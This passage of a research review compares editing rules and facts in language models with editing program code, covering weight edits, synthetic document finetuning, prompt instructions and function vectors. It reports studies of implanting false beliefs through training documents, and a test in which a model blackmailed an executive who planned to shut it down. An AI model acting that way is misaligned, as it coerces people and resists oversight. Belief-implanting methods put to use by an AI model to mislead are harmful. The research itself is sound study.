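On Qwen2-7B, rule understanding rose by 68 points, about 63 of which came from supplying every form of the rule. This is not very surprising, because in the printed example the question that tests the description repeats the edit's description prompt word for word. A model given only the formula has to infer the answer, while DMLE has already supplied it. The scores of 19.63% and 87.63% therefore measure rather different abilities.

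Layer choice matters more for instance portability. It accounts for about 13 of the 25 points gained on Qwen2-7B, and about 5 of the 15 gained on LLaMA-3-8B. But the benefit may not depend on the tracing having found the right layers. If several edits use the same key in the same layer, the matrix cannot return a different value for each. If one key is given the values 4 and 6, for example, the least-squares fit returns 5, which is wrong for both. Moving the instances to other layers removes them from this conflict. Dong and colleagues attributed the drop in MEMIT's success in their tests to a similar conflict between edits. Swapping the layers, so that instances go into the early ones and formulas into the middle ones, would test this explanation. If the swapped version did as well, the tracing would have contributed little.

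DMLE's approach resembles patching several copies of a rule. In a software project, the formula for the geometric mean might be in the code, a description in the manual, and a worked example in a test file. Somebody who changes the formula has to correct the manual and the worked example by hand. But every calculation runs the code, so changing the formula there changes the result for every pair of numbers. With MEMIT, changing the formula alone was usually not enough. DMLE needs the new formula, description and worked example, and even then the edited Qwen2-7B got about a third of the numerical questions wrong.

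Testing whether the three edits changed a common rule requires a kind of question that none of them covers. For example, one could ask the edited model whether the geometric mean of 16 and 9 is greater than 10, or ask it to write a Python function that computes the geometric mean. Success on such questions would suggest that the edits had changed a common rule, while success only on formulas, descriptions and worked examples would suggest that each edit had fixed its own kind of question.

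All this evidence comes from models with 6 to 8 billion weights, released in 2024 or earlier, and much larger models may connect the forms of a rule better. Wang and colleagues chose only rules that fit into a single-line formula and left out long ones and ones with many conditions. Their scores also depend on how well DeepSeek-V3.2 judges whether two formulas or descriptions mean the same.

The tests also don't cover chains of rules, where the conclusion of one is the premise of the next. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) has a suitable design, though it supplies the rules from outside the model instead of editing them in. Its 4.94 million rules are deliberately odd (for example, entering a forest sets a person on fire) and can be linked in chains of up to four steps. Editing one rule in such a chain would show whether the change carries through to the end.

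### Changing the definition of a category

A definition is also a kind of rule, because it determines what belongs to a category. If a program had a function `is_station(x)`, a change to it would apply to every place the program checks. In *RelEdit*, Niu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested the equivalent in language models. They took 452 concepts from DBpedia, a public database, and edited models to give each concept the definition of another. They then asked whether particular things belonged to the edited concept.

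If a program's definition of "train station" were replaced with that of "video game", the program would stop counting Seppu Station as a train station and start counting every video game as one. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make edits of this kind to LLaMA-2-7B. When the new definitions came from related concepts, the model gave them correctly 99.66% of the time but still classified things mostly by the old definitions, accepting 59% of the old members and only 19% of the new ones. When the definitions came from unrelated concepts, it accepted 56% of the old members and 12% of the new ones.

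These figures have to be read together. After edits with MEND, GPT2-XL accepted 98% of new members but also nearly 100% of old ones, so it was answering yes to almost everything. Niu and colleagues consider putting the new definition in the prompt the most promising approach, but some of its results have the same problem. Mistral-7B, for example, accepted 94% of new members and over 99% of old ones.

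An edit should not always remove every old member. In the paper's opening example, a broader definition of gender adds non-binary people but still includes men and women. This matters less for the edits tested, which replaced definitions with those of different concepts, but related concepts may still share some members. The low acceptance of new members is therefore the more informative result for LLaMA-2-7B.

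A model may also have learned what Seppu Station is separately from the definition of a train station, since the name alone identifies it as a station. When Niu and colleagues added three or five edits about individual members to each MEMIT edit, the model sorted members somewhat better but became slightly worse at answering whether two concepts belong to the same broader category. Again, the extra edits helped only with the kind of question they covered.

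### Rules about legal and medical cases

*RuleEdit* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that shares its name with Zhang's but is unrelated to it. It covers law, medicine and history, and most of its rules apply to a whole class of cases. For example, one medical rule is that anticoagulants prevent blood clots. In the test, the model reads that warfarin is an anticoagulant and has to give warfarin's effect. It has to recognise that the rule applies, but then it only has to repeat the rule's answer, whereas with the geometric mean it has to calculate a different answer for each pair of numbers.

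Zhou and colleagues also developed a method, Rule-Transfer Editing, which does not change the model's weights. A second network compresses each rule into a set of vectors and stores them in a bank. For each question, another network combines the relevant entries into a prefix that the model's attention can use in every layer. They trained these networks partly on cases to which the rules apply, much as *PropMEND* trains on questions that follow from a fact.

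They compared methods on LLaMA-2-7B by adding roughly 945 rules from all three fields one after another. The scores measure how far the words of each answer overlap with the correct one:

| Method | The rule itself | Rewordings | Cases under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| GRACE | 85.8 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Rule-Transfer Editing | 38.8 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| The same without the prefix | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

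ROME's scores mostly reflect damage that accumulated over successive edits. After edits to only three rules from the same mixed set, ROME scored 95.3 on cases, though three rules are too few to show how well it generalises. GRACE again learned the edited prompts and almost nothing else.

Rule-Transfer Editing has the most program-like pattern, because its scores for a rule, the rule's rewordings and the rule's cases are nearly the same. One would expect this if all three depended on one stored entry, as callers depend on a function. However, the scores are low, and the averages do not show whether the model gets the cases right for the same rules it states correctly. The shared entry is also in a bank outside the model, so the method's success does not show that the model's own weights contain anything similar.

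Zhou and colleagues did not test cases just outside a rule. In one of their legal examples, the rule sets a penalty for drivers whose breath alcohol is between 0.20% and 0.80%, and the question is about a driver at 0.56%. A model that had only linked drink-driving with that penalty would answer correctly. Also asking about a driver at 0.15% would show whether the model applied the limits, as a program with the same rule would.

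## Do facts and rules taught by further training carry over better than direct weight edits?

Direct weight edits usually add one short statement to a model without adding what follows from it. Models learned their original facts from text that mentions each fact in many settings. Synthetic document finetuning imitates this. Researchers generate thousands of documents in which a changed fact or rule holds, then train the model further on them. This is closer than ROME to editing a program's source because it works through training data. But it only adds text, and the effects of the old text are still in the weights.

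### Forty thousand documents for one claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used the method to teach false claims to Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when recipes normally say 350°F. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background, reasons and likely consequences.
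2. Have a language model propose types of document (textbooks, news articles, academic papers) and specific ideas for each type. It then writes the documents, criticises them and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
3. Put the same tag at the start of every document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
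4. Train the model to predict the text, though not the tag. The training leaves the original weights alone and adjusts an adapter, a smaller set of numbers that is added to them.
5. Test whether the model uses the claim as well as repeating it.

The editor can also use the description in the first step to settle some of the questions that Hase and colleagues raised about what should follow from a changed fact. For example, if the edit says that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, the editor chooses whether a year on Earth has a different length and writes that down, whereas in a program the code would determine the answer.

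### How deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues call an implanted belief deep if it behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. It should affect related tasks, survive challenges, and look like genuine knowledge inside the network. They tested 24 claims of four kinds:

- false events from after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS
- false events from before then, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to LIV Golf
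- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

They compared training on the documents with prompting and direct editing. For prompting, they had a Claude model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions and kept the most effective. For direct editing, they split each description into single-sentence facts and applied AlphaEdit.

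The researchers tested whether a claim spread by giving models tasks that depended on it but did not mention it. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about temperature safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. Prompting and training on documents both made models use the claims in these tasks, except for many of the egregious ones. AlphaEdit mostly failed. It was designed for short facts with a compact subject, so these long descriptions did not suit it, but giving it many more rewrites of each fact did not consistently help.

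Slocum and colleagues challenged models that had been given false claims through either prompts or training on documents. They told the models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up, while models trained on documents usually kept all but the least plausible claims. Longer reasoning also made little difference. In one example, a Qwen model noted that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F, so the old value was evidently still available to it, as it often is after a direct edit.

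Of these claims, the inverse cube law is the most like an edited rule. In a program that computes Newton's formula, a programmer would change r² to r³, and doubling the distance would then divide the force by 8 instead of 4 wherever the program used the formula. The trained model did use the inverse cube law in physics problems, and the law even affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But the effect of the training depended on how the subject was raised. When asked to criticise a text that stated the law, the model could identify the law as false.

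The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training, which explained about 60% of the variation on most measures. A computer program, by contrast, runs √(a+b) as easily as √(ab), however odd the new formula looks.

### Looking for the belief inside the network

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on statements about ordinary facts to separate true from false, then applied them to the implanted claims. After either prompting or document training, the probes usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. The prompted models abandoned their claims easily, so passing this test can't be strong evidence of a deep belief.

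A harder version used a smaller Llama model with 20 false claims and 20 true ones implanted together. The probe was trained on these and on some untouched facts, always excluding the topic it would be tested on. It could identify most of the implanted falsehoods, but not the false events from after the training data ended or three of the five from before.

The probe may have been detecting something other than disbelief. The synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and some of what the probe relied on seems to reflect how normal a statement is. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, got a more favourable result with a different method. They translated a Qwen model's middle-layer activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were rare when the model discussed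 a false claim from its training documents, but not when it discussed other false claims.

### What the documents need to contain

To test what makes training documents effective, Slocum and colleagues started with poor ones that contradicted the description in places, supported the claim only vaguely, and contained obvious slips such as "[Name Here]". They then had a model correct one kind of fault at a time. Making the documents consistent and making them support the claim more directly each helped substantially, while making them realistic mattered much less. It made no difference whether the people and institutions in them were famous, fictional or absent.

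Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different prompts generated them. At one extreme, the documents were all paraphrases of the description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as models trained on more varied documents, but they were much worse at using the claim in related tasks. So a model can learn to state a claim from repetition alone, but to use it widely, it seems to need training text that uses the claim in many ways.

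Even then, a model may not use a claim it can state. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describe this as one of the biggest problems in their work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Their models could answer direct questions about the new information but often did not use it during tasks. One remedy was to make the documents more relevant to the task. If the test involves rewriting TypeScript code, a document about European regulators preferring defensive programming may have no effect, while one about how the rules apply to TypeScript services may work. Højmark and Scheurer suspect that the failure to use new information is mainly a weakness of smaller models.

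*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a similar gap. Training a model on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed its attitude when asked directly about these topics, but not its behaviour in related tasks. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), models were trained on repeated false claims, and their new beliefs also carried over imperfectly to other languages.

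Slocum's results look better partly because of the model and the choice of claims. Across models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger ones took on false claims at least as strongly as smaller ones, and the method worked especially well on GPT-4.1. It is therefore unlikely to fail just because a model is stronger, though stronger models may also be better at noticing contradictions.

### Side effects, and a patch made for an earlier version

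Training a finished chat model on documents can damage it. Højmark and Scheurer found that 2% to 10% of one model's responses ended in gibberish because it had partly unlearned how to stop. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found another effect, which they call reality drift, in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They trained Qwen3-14B on documents that described AI systems with unusual habits, such as promoting themselves. The documents were not about Harry Potter, but the trained model gave a 55% probability that he was real, up from 1% before training.

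Their remedy, grafting, starts from the base model, the version that exists before chat training. They train that version on the documents, work out how its weights changed, and add the change to the chat model:

$$\theta_{\text{grafted}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + (\theta_{\text{base, after documents}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Each θ stands for all the weights of one version. Programmers do something similar when they write a patch for an older release and apply it to a newer one. For five false claims, the scores were:

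| Model | Belief in the claims | General ability | Telling real from made-up | Consistency of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Chat model trained on documents | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| The same, stopped early | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

Weaker belief in the claims doesn't seem to explain why the grafted model was damaged less. In the third row, the model whose training was stopped early showed about as much belief in them and still did much worse on everything else.

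Grafting also worked on a model with 284 billion weights, and one change to an OLMo model carried over to every later version of it. But grafting fails if the versions are too far apart. According to *Graft organisms*, a collection of adapters for such experiments, a change trained on a 7-billion-weight model straight after its main pretraining carried almost nothing over to the finished chat model. Software patches can fail for a similar reason, when the surrounding code has changed too much. A patching tool usually reports an error when this happens, whereas adding a change to a model's weights always appears to succeed.

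Nutter and colleagues got the cleanest result with a slower procedure. They added the documents before chat training, then redid the chat training, and found almost no reality drift. Grafting avoided only about a third of the drift in that experiment. Of the methods covered here, redoing the chat training is the closest to editing a program's source and recompiling it. The comparison holds up well, because the later stages of training fit the change better when they come after it.

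### Facts that work in only one direction

Facts taught by further training have failed to carry over even to questions that reverse their order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and the description in the same order. For facts taught with the description first, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts taught with the name first, it scored 50.0% in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse, where the right name was no more probable than a random one.

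A database that stores the composer and the work in one row allows searches by either column. GPT-3 could generally recall a fact only in the order it was trained on. Adding paraphrases, using larger models and training on other facts in both orders did not help. But models can easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so they don't lack the necessary logic.

Word order also mattered for instructions, which are closer to rules than facts are. Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on sentences of the form "Answer *question* with *answer*", and the models gave the right answer over 80% of the time. Models trained on "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*" were right less than 7% of the time. A programmer could write both sentences as the same `if` statement.

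Later work traced part of the problem to how models are trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Changing how Llama was trained raised its score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the order reversed but names kept intact, which made them far better at reversal questions.

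Both remedies train the model on the reverse direction rather than giving it a fact that it can retrieve in either direction. Guo and colleagues found the same limitation in direct edits to diffusion models. Synthetic documents probably avoid much of the problem simply because a varied collection mentions the same fact in both orders.

### Recovering a rule from its results

Models can sometimes learn rules that their training text never states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on the results of 19 functions with meaningless names. A typical text was a few lines of Python that applied one function to the number 19 and gave the result, 6. No text defined the function, but the model could write a correct definition of most of the simple ones, such as dividing by 3 and rounding down. It could also work backwards from a result to an input.

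The model could have produced the results from a memorised table, since training covered the whole numbers from −99 to 98, with about 13 examples of each input for each function. A table would not explain the definitions, because the model was never shown any for these functions. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model could work backwards despite the reversal curse because models already know how to invert simple functions, whereas an invented title can't be worked out from a composer's name.

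The model did less well at combining the functions, even though it had been trained on such combinations of other functions. It beat the baseline by only 6% when one function's result was fed into another, and by 20% when functions were added or subtracted. In a program, `f(g(x))` works as soon as both functions exist. The functions were also new to the model, so the training didn't have to replace an old rule. Retraining the model to compute `geomean` as √(a+b) would be a harder test.

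In another experiment, the training texts gave only distances between named cities and "City 50337", which stood for Paris. Across five cities disguised this way, the model named the right one 56% of the time. It also gave the right local food an average probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, although none of the training texts mentioned food.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes later work in the same direction, including models that can describe a behaviour after being trained only to display it. The paper itself studies the opposite step, in which models use facts stated in earlier training to draw conclusions about new examples. Stating a rule may also teach it more efficiently than showing its results. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) estimates that one instruction is worth 100 examples.

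Whether training or prompting works better seems to depend on the information. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used datasets designed so that earlier knowledge could not help, and found that models sometimes generalise better from the prompt than from training. Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 examples in its prompt, and no chance to reason in writing, than it did after training. Both results make sense if models can easily use a fact stated in the prompt, but identifying a city from hundreds of distances takes more computation than one pass through the network allows.

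Lampinen and colleagues also improved training by putting the information in a model's prompt, having the model generate inferences from it, and adding those inferences to the training data. A follow-up from the same group instead proposes giving a model a memory of past experiences to use alongside its weights.

### Editing a rule or relearning what it covers

Synthetic document finetuning works much like Lampinen's remedy, on a larger scale. The model that writes the documents has the description in its prompt, infers what would follow, and writes it down thousands of times. The trained model then learns many of the consequences directly from the documents, whereas a programmer who changes `geomean` doesn't have to write out the consequences because the program computes them.

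This makes the method's wide reach harder to interpret. If the documents mention that hot ovens wear out sooner, a model may suggest a higher maintenance budget because it memorised that sentence, not because it reasoned about 450°F. The poor results with paraphrases fit this explanation. But memorisation can't explain everything, because Treutlein's models answered kinds of question deliberately excluded from their training. Training evidently can create a single state on which many answers depend, something like the common cause that Evans and Davies described.

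The method is probably best described as relearning a large part of the behaviour, though it sometimes also changes behaviour that the training documents didn't cover. To test how far this goes, one could delete every document that mentions wear, repairs or equipment costs, train a second model on the rest, and ask both models for the budget. If the second model did as well as the first, it would have derived the consequence without being taught it, as a program does.

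The form of the weight change alone does not determine how well an edit carries over. A ROME edit alters one matrix, while an adapter usually alters matrices in many layers. But Slocum and colleagues also implanted claims with rank-one adapters, which have the same simple form as a ROME edit, when they trained for ten passes through the documents instead of one. Anyone who keeps an adapter separate from the original weights can also undo the whole edit by removing it.

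## Does changing an instruction in the prompt work like changing a line of code?

The prompt is the closest thing in a language model to a stored program. People can read and edit it, it stays in place while the model works, and the model can attend to it when generating each token of the answer.

### Stabler's conditions for a prompt

Suppose a prompt contains the lines of the divisor program, gives x = 6 and y = 4, and asks the model to write both numbers after every step. We can check this case against Stabler's four conditions for using a program.

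The system needs a distinct state for each set of values the program's memory can hold. A model that writes out (6, 4), (2, 4), (4, 2) and (2, 2) has a distinct state for each pair, because each is a different text and produces different activations. If the model answers 2 straight away, any intermediate pairs must be in its activations, and finding them would require an intervention.

The system also needs states that encode the instructions. The prompt provides these, because the computer stores each line's tokens and the model turns them into vectors that later positions can use.

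There also has to be a control mechanism to determine which instruction takes effect. Attention is the obvious candidate. When the model is about to subtract, attention would have to give most weight to L4, and afterwards to L1, much as a program counter moves from line to line. But unlike a program counter, which selects one instruction at a time, attention spreads its weight over all the earlier tokens, so several instructions can influence the same step.

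Finally, the encoded instruction must cause the next state. This is the hardest condition to check, because a model that learned Euclid's method in training could write the right pairs without using the instructions in the prompt. Changing an instruction tests this. For example, if L4 is changed to lead to the halt line, a model that follows the prompt should answer 6 for 9 and 3. Prompts that change a familiar rule are therefore much better evidence than prompts that state one correctly.

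### A prompted model as a universal computer

The strongest case for treating prompts as programs comes from work on Turing machines. A Turing machine is a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. A finite table determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape.

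Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used the language model Flan-U-PaLM 540B to run a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols. Ordinary software around the model repeats this cycle:

1. Fetch the current instruction, which is a prompt, from an external memory.
2. Insert the symbol from the current cell of the tape.
3. Send the prompt to the model.
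4. Find the assignments in the model's output and carry them out, which updates the tape, the position and the next instruction.

With its abbreviations put into words, the prompt for state A ends like this when the current symbol is 0:

```
result = "write 0, move right, go to B"
if 0 == 1 then result = "write 1, move right, go to A"
result
```

The model should output the first string, because 0 does not equal 1. Worked examples of similar conditionals come before every instruction. At each step the model only has to output the right string, and the loop carries out all other operations.

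Schuurmans limited the loop's own processing to operations that need only a fixed amount of memory, so the loop could not be a universal computer by itself. Neither could the model, because it accepted only inputs of limited length. The combination is universal because the external memory can grow without limit.

To check the simulation, Schuurmans turned off the randomness in the model's output and ran every prompt that could occur. There are 29, because 15 states and two symbols make 30 combinations and one state does the same thing for both symbols. The model answered all 29 correctly. Every step of every computation uses one of these prompts, so the correct answers are enough to show that the whole simulation works.

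A program in this system can be edited on the tape or in the prompts. The tape holds the programs for the universal machine, and editing them works as it should because the altered tape still leads only to the 29 checked prompts. But if someone edits the prompt for state A so that the machine writes 1 instead of 0, nobody has checked the new prompt. A processor would execute the new line as reliably as the old one, but the model might not, since Schuurmans found its behaviour brittle. Some other models failed, short wording seemed essential, and conditionals with an "else" never worked reliably. Stabler's definition of using a programming language requires a system to run a substantial number of programs in it, and 29 carefully worded prompts do not establish that.

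Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed most of the loop. They translated the same universal machine into 2,027 rules, each specifying the output for one pair of symbols. Gemini 1.5 Pro received all the rules and the current pair. The software added the model's output to the end of a long string, moved along by one symbol and repeated, so it no longer had to interpret the output. This is very slow. With a string of ten symbols, moving one cell to the left takes 20 steps and moving one to the right takes up to 850. But the model applied all 2,027 rules correctly.

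Schuurmans and colleagues also proved that a much simpler model, which predicts each symbol from only the previous three, can simulate any Turing machine if run this way. Universality therefore requires little more than accurate lookup. Still, a prompt edit depends largely on accurate lookup, and Gemini accurately looked up rules from a long list that it could not have guessed. They do not report changing one rule to check that its output changes while the outputs of the other 2,026 stay the same. Their prompt also contains the rule set more than once, so an editor would have to change every copy, as with duplicated code.

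### Turning examples into an internal state

A prompt can also convey a rule through examples. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model will probably continue with "late". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the internal state that carries such a rule. They worked with attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer, and proceeded in four steps:

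1. Run the model on many prompts with examples of one task, such as finding opposites, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show a rule. Replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer.
3. Add up the averages for the heads with the largest effects across tasks (ten heads in GPT-J). The sum is the function vector for the task.
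4. Add this vector to the activations at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the network.

Across six tasks, GPT-J gave the right answer 5.5% of the time when the prompt contained only the question, and 57.5% of the time with the vector added. For Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector reproduces.

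The vector for opposites even worked when the prompt called for a synonym. When GPT-J had to complete a sentence saying that a word "can be understood as a synonym for" something, it gave the word's opposite 52.7% of the time with the vector and 2.4% of the time without it.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson used a simpler method in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). They took the whole activation at the last token of a prompt with examples and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a prompt without examples. Across 18 tasks, models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt.

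They then gave the model a prompt with examples of one task and inserted the vector for a conflicting task. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other conflicts, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers could still use the examples but mostly did not. This resembles compiled code, where changing the source has no effect on a version that is already running.

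Todd and colleagues compare function vectors to the references that programs use to call functions. The comparison fits well because adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector triggers a procedure in later layers rather than performing the task. Moving a vector therefore only selects a procedure that the model already has, as in the experiment that switched Claude 3.5 Haiku from opposites to synonyms.

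The transfer is also uneven. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J's accuracy with the vector was 46.1%. On the original six tasks, its accuracy averaged 40.0% across 20 other prompt formats and varied widely between formats. Adding two vectors only partly produced the combined task. Hendel and colleagues tested only simple tasks with one-token answers, and they note that harder tasks may need more than one vector.

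*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a weighted mixture of the examples in the prompt. If so, the vector should work badly for rules that no blended example could convey, such as one that translates English words into French and French words into English.

### Is a prompt a temporary change to the weights?

There is a mathematical connection between prompts and weight edits. *Learning without training* (2025) argues that the context in a prompt acts like a rank-one change to the MLP weights, the same form of change that ROME makes. In a simplified version, let a be the vector that reaches an MLP layer when the prompt has no instruction, and a′ the vector that reaches it with the instruction. If W is the layer's first matrix, then

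$$W a' = (W + \Delta W)\,a, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^{\top}}{a^{\top}a}$$

With the instruction, the layer therefore produces exactly the same output as it would with a changed matrix and no instruction. If W is the identity matrix, a is (1, 0) and a′ is (0, 1), then the changed matrix is the one in the two-direction ROME example.

But ROME's matrix stays the same for every later input, while a and a′ depend on the question and the position in the text, so each question gets its own ΔW. An instruction works like a single edit only if all these changes implement the same rule. The formula doesn't guarantee that, so it has to be tested.

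### A familiar rule with one change

Most of these tasks don't require the model to give up a rule it knows. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested models on tasks that do, by changing the conditions of familiar ones. One task was to add numbers in base 9, where 7 + 2 makes one nine and no units, so 27 + 62 is 100, not 89. Switching a program to base 9 would take one change, from `base = 10` to `base = 9`.

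Across 11 kinds of task, the models, including GPT-4, had some success under the changed conditions but did clearly worse than under the usual ones. An addition program would be equally accurate in either base. The models evidently used the instruction, but their skill at ordinary addition did not fully carry over to the new base.

Only sums whose answers differ between base 9 and base 10 can show whether a model follows an instruction to add in base 9. In base 9, 23 + 14 is 37, the same as in base 10, because no pair of digits adds up to nine or more. This is true of about 24% of pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9, so a model that ignored the instruction and added perfectly in base 10 would still get nearly a quarter of the sums right.

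The models in that study are now old, and newer ones can write out a long calculation before answering. This should help a great deal with base-9 arithmetic, where the difficulty is applying an unusual rule consistently. It may help less when a prompt contradicts something the model learned in training.

### False facts in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger put false statements in a labelled section of the system prompt, the part of a prompt that sets up a conversation. One statement was that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. They then asked questions whose answers depended on it, such as how old Apple is. Their main model was Qwen3-8B.

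On one set of 80 false facts, the ordinary model acted on the supplied fact in 30% of its answers. In only 8% of all its answers, it acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger count only the 8%, because they want models to treat the fact as their own knowledge. The 30% is more relevant to a comparison with programs, because a program that reads a value from a settings file uses that value whether or not it also prints the file's name.

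They also asked the model whether the fact was accurate and then told it twice that reliable sources disagreed. The ordinary model kept asserting the false fact throughout the conversation only 0.6% of the time. Judging a fact is a harder test than using it, but the model's activations also suggested a conflict. When Sutradhar and Roger checked them for words such as "false", as they did with document-trained models, these words were common just after a false fact and almost absent after a true one. By contrast, a program that reads `founded = 1995` has no other knowledge of Apple to check it against.

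They then trained the model to accept whatever appeared in the labelled section. Each training document began with a false fact in that section, and the rest of the document assumed the fact was true. This is a form of synthetic document finetuning in which the prompt supplies the fact, so one round of training can work for facts chosen later. On simple questions about facts that were not in the training data, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 facts, and to 86% after training on 10,000. The main trained version also kept to the false fact in 47% of the conversations where the user challenged it.

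Removing the label also removed the edit when the learning rate was low enough. At higher learning rates, which change the weights more at each step, the model treated the false facts as true even without the label. Training therefore has to be limited if the fact is to be stored only in the prompt.

A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the supplied facts after training but cited the prompt in most of those answers. That is a good result by the standard of a program edit. The training makes these models more like an interpreter, which uses whatever value is in a given slot, although they still acted on the most implausible facts less often than on the others.

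Sutradhar and Roger also tried changing a goal. They gave a trained version of the larger model a simulated office inbox whose emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 11 of 60 runs with no stated goal, and in 23 of 60 when the system prompt told it to put practical results before ethics. Three other goals did not raise the rate. So an instruction can have a large effect and still only change how often a behaviour occurs, partly because the software picks tokens at random.

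Editing a prompt can also change answers that it should leave alone. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that state a new fact along with examples of how to use it. For instance, a prompt that states a new fact about which iPhone is newest should not change the model's answer about the newest iPad. With the best earlier method of this type, Llama-3.2-3B gave the new answer 87.1% of the time but kept its answers about neighbouring facts only 41.0% of the time. The paper's own method chooses a better mixture of examples and raised the second figure to 63.4%. Some of those examples restate facts that should not change, whereas programmers don't normally have to list the lines that an edit should leave alone.

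The fault probably lies partly in how models use the facts they are given. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained models to write out their reasoning from facts that a search system had put in the prompt. These models scored 93% on neighbouring facts, even when the search system had more than 20,000 edits to search through.

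### A thousand rules in one prompt

A long program can contain thousands of functions, and adding one more does not make the others less reliable. RuleWorld, an August 2026 benchmark from *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, tests whether this is also true of rules in a prompt, using deliberately odd rules. Each question needs one rule, several independent rules, or a chain in which each conclusion leads to the next rule. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers when the prompt contains 1,000 rules in plain English.

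| Model | One rule | Several separate rules | Chain of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.0 | 67.0 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 90.0 | 72.4 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100.0 | 76.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 91.1 | 46.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 64.3 |

Chains are by far the hardest. GPT-5.1 made no mistakes when applying a single rule but completed only 28% of the chains. Some of the difference is because a link in a chain can need several rules, but the model also has to use the conclusion it has just drawn to find each new rule.

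GPT-5.5's 80% score may partly reflect how it worded its answers, since it did worse with one rule than with several and got 98% of the single-rule questions right when the rules were in logical notation. Stronger models have come out since these tests.

Three of the models tested were less accurate when irrelevant rules increased the prompt from 100 rules to 1,000. Even when the prompt contained only the rules each question needed, average scores were between 74% and 90%. So models lose accuracy when they have to search for the right rule, and they also misapply some rules they don't have to search for. The first problem has no real counterpart in a program, where each call names the function to run.

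The paper's remedy, DynaRule, gives the model something closer to a program counter. It converts each rule into vectors that attention can use directly, and trains a 7-billion-parameter model to produce a special search token whenever it needs new rules. The activation at that token selects the rules for the next step, which replace the previous ones. In a four-step example, attention moved from one pair of rules to the next as the reasoning progressed.

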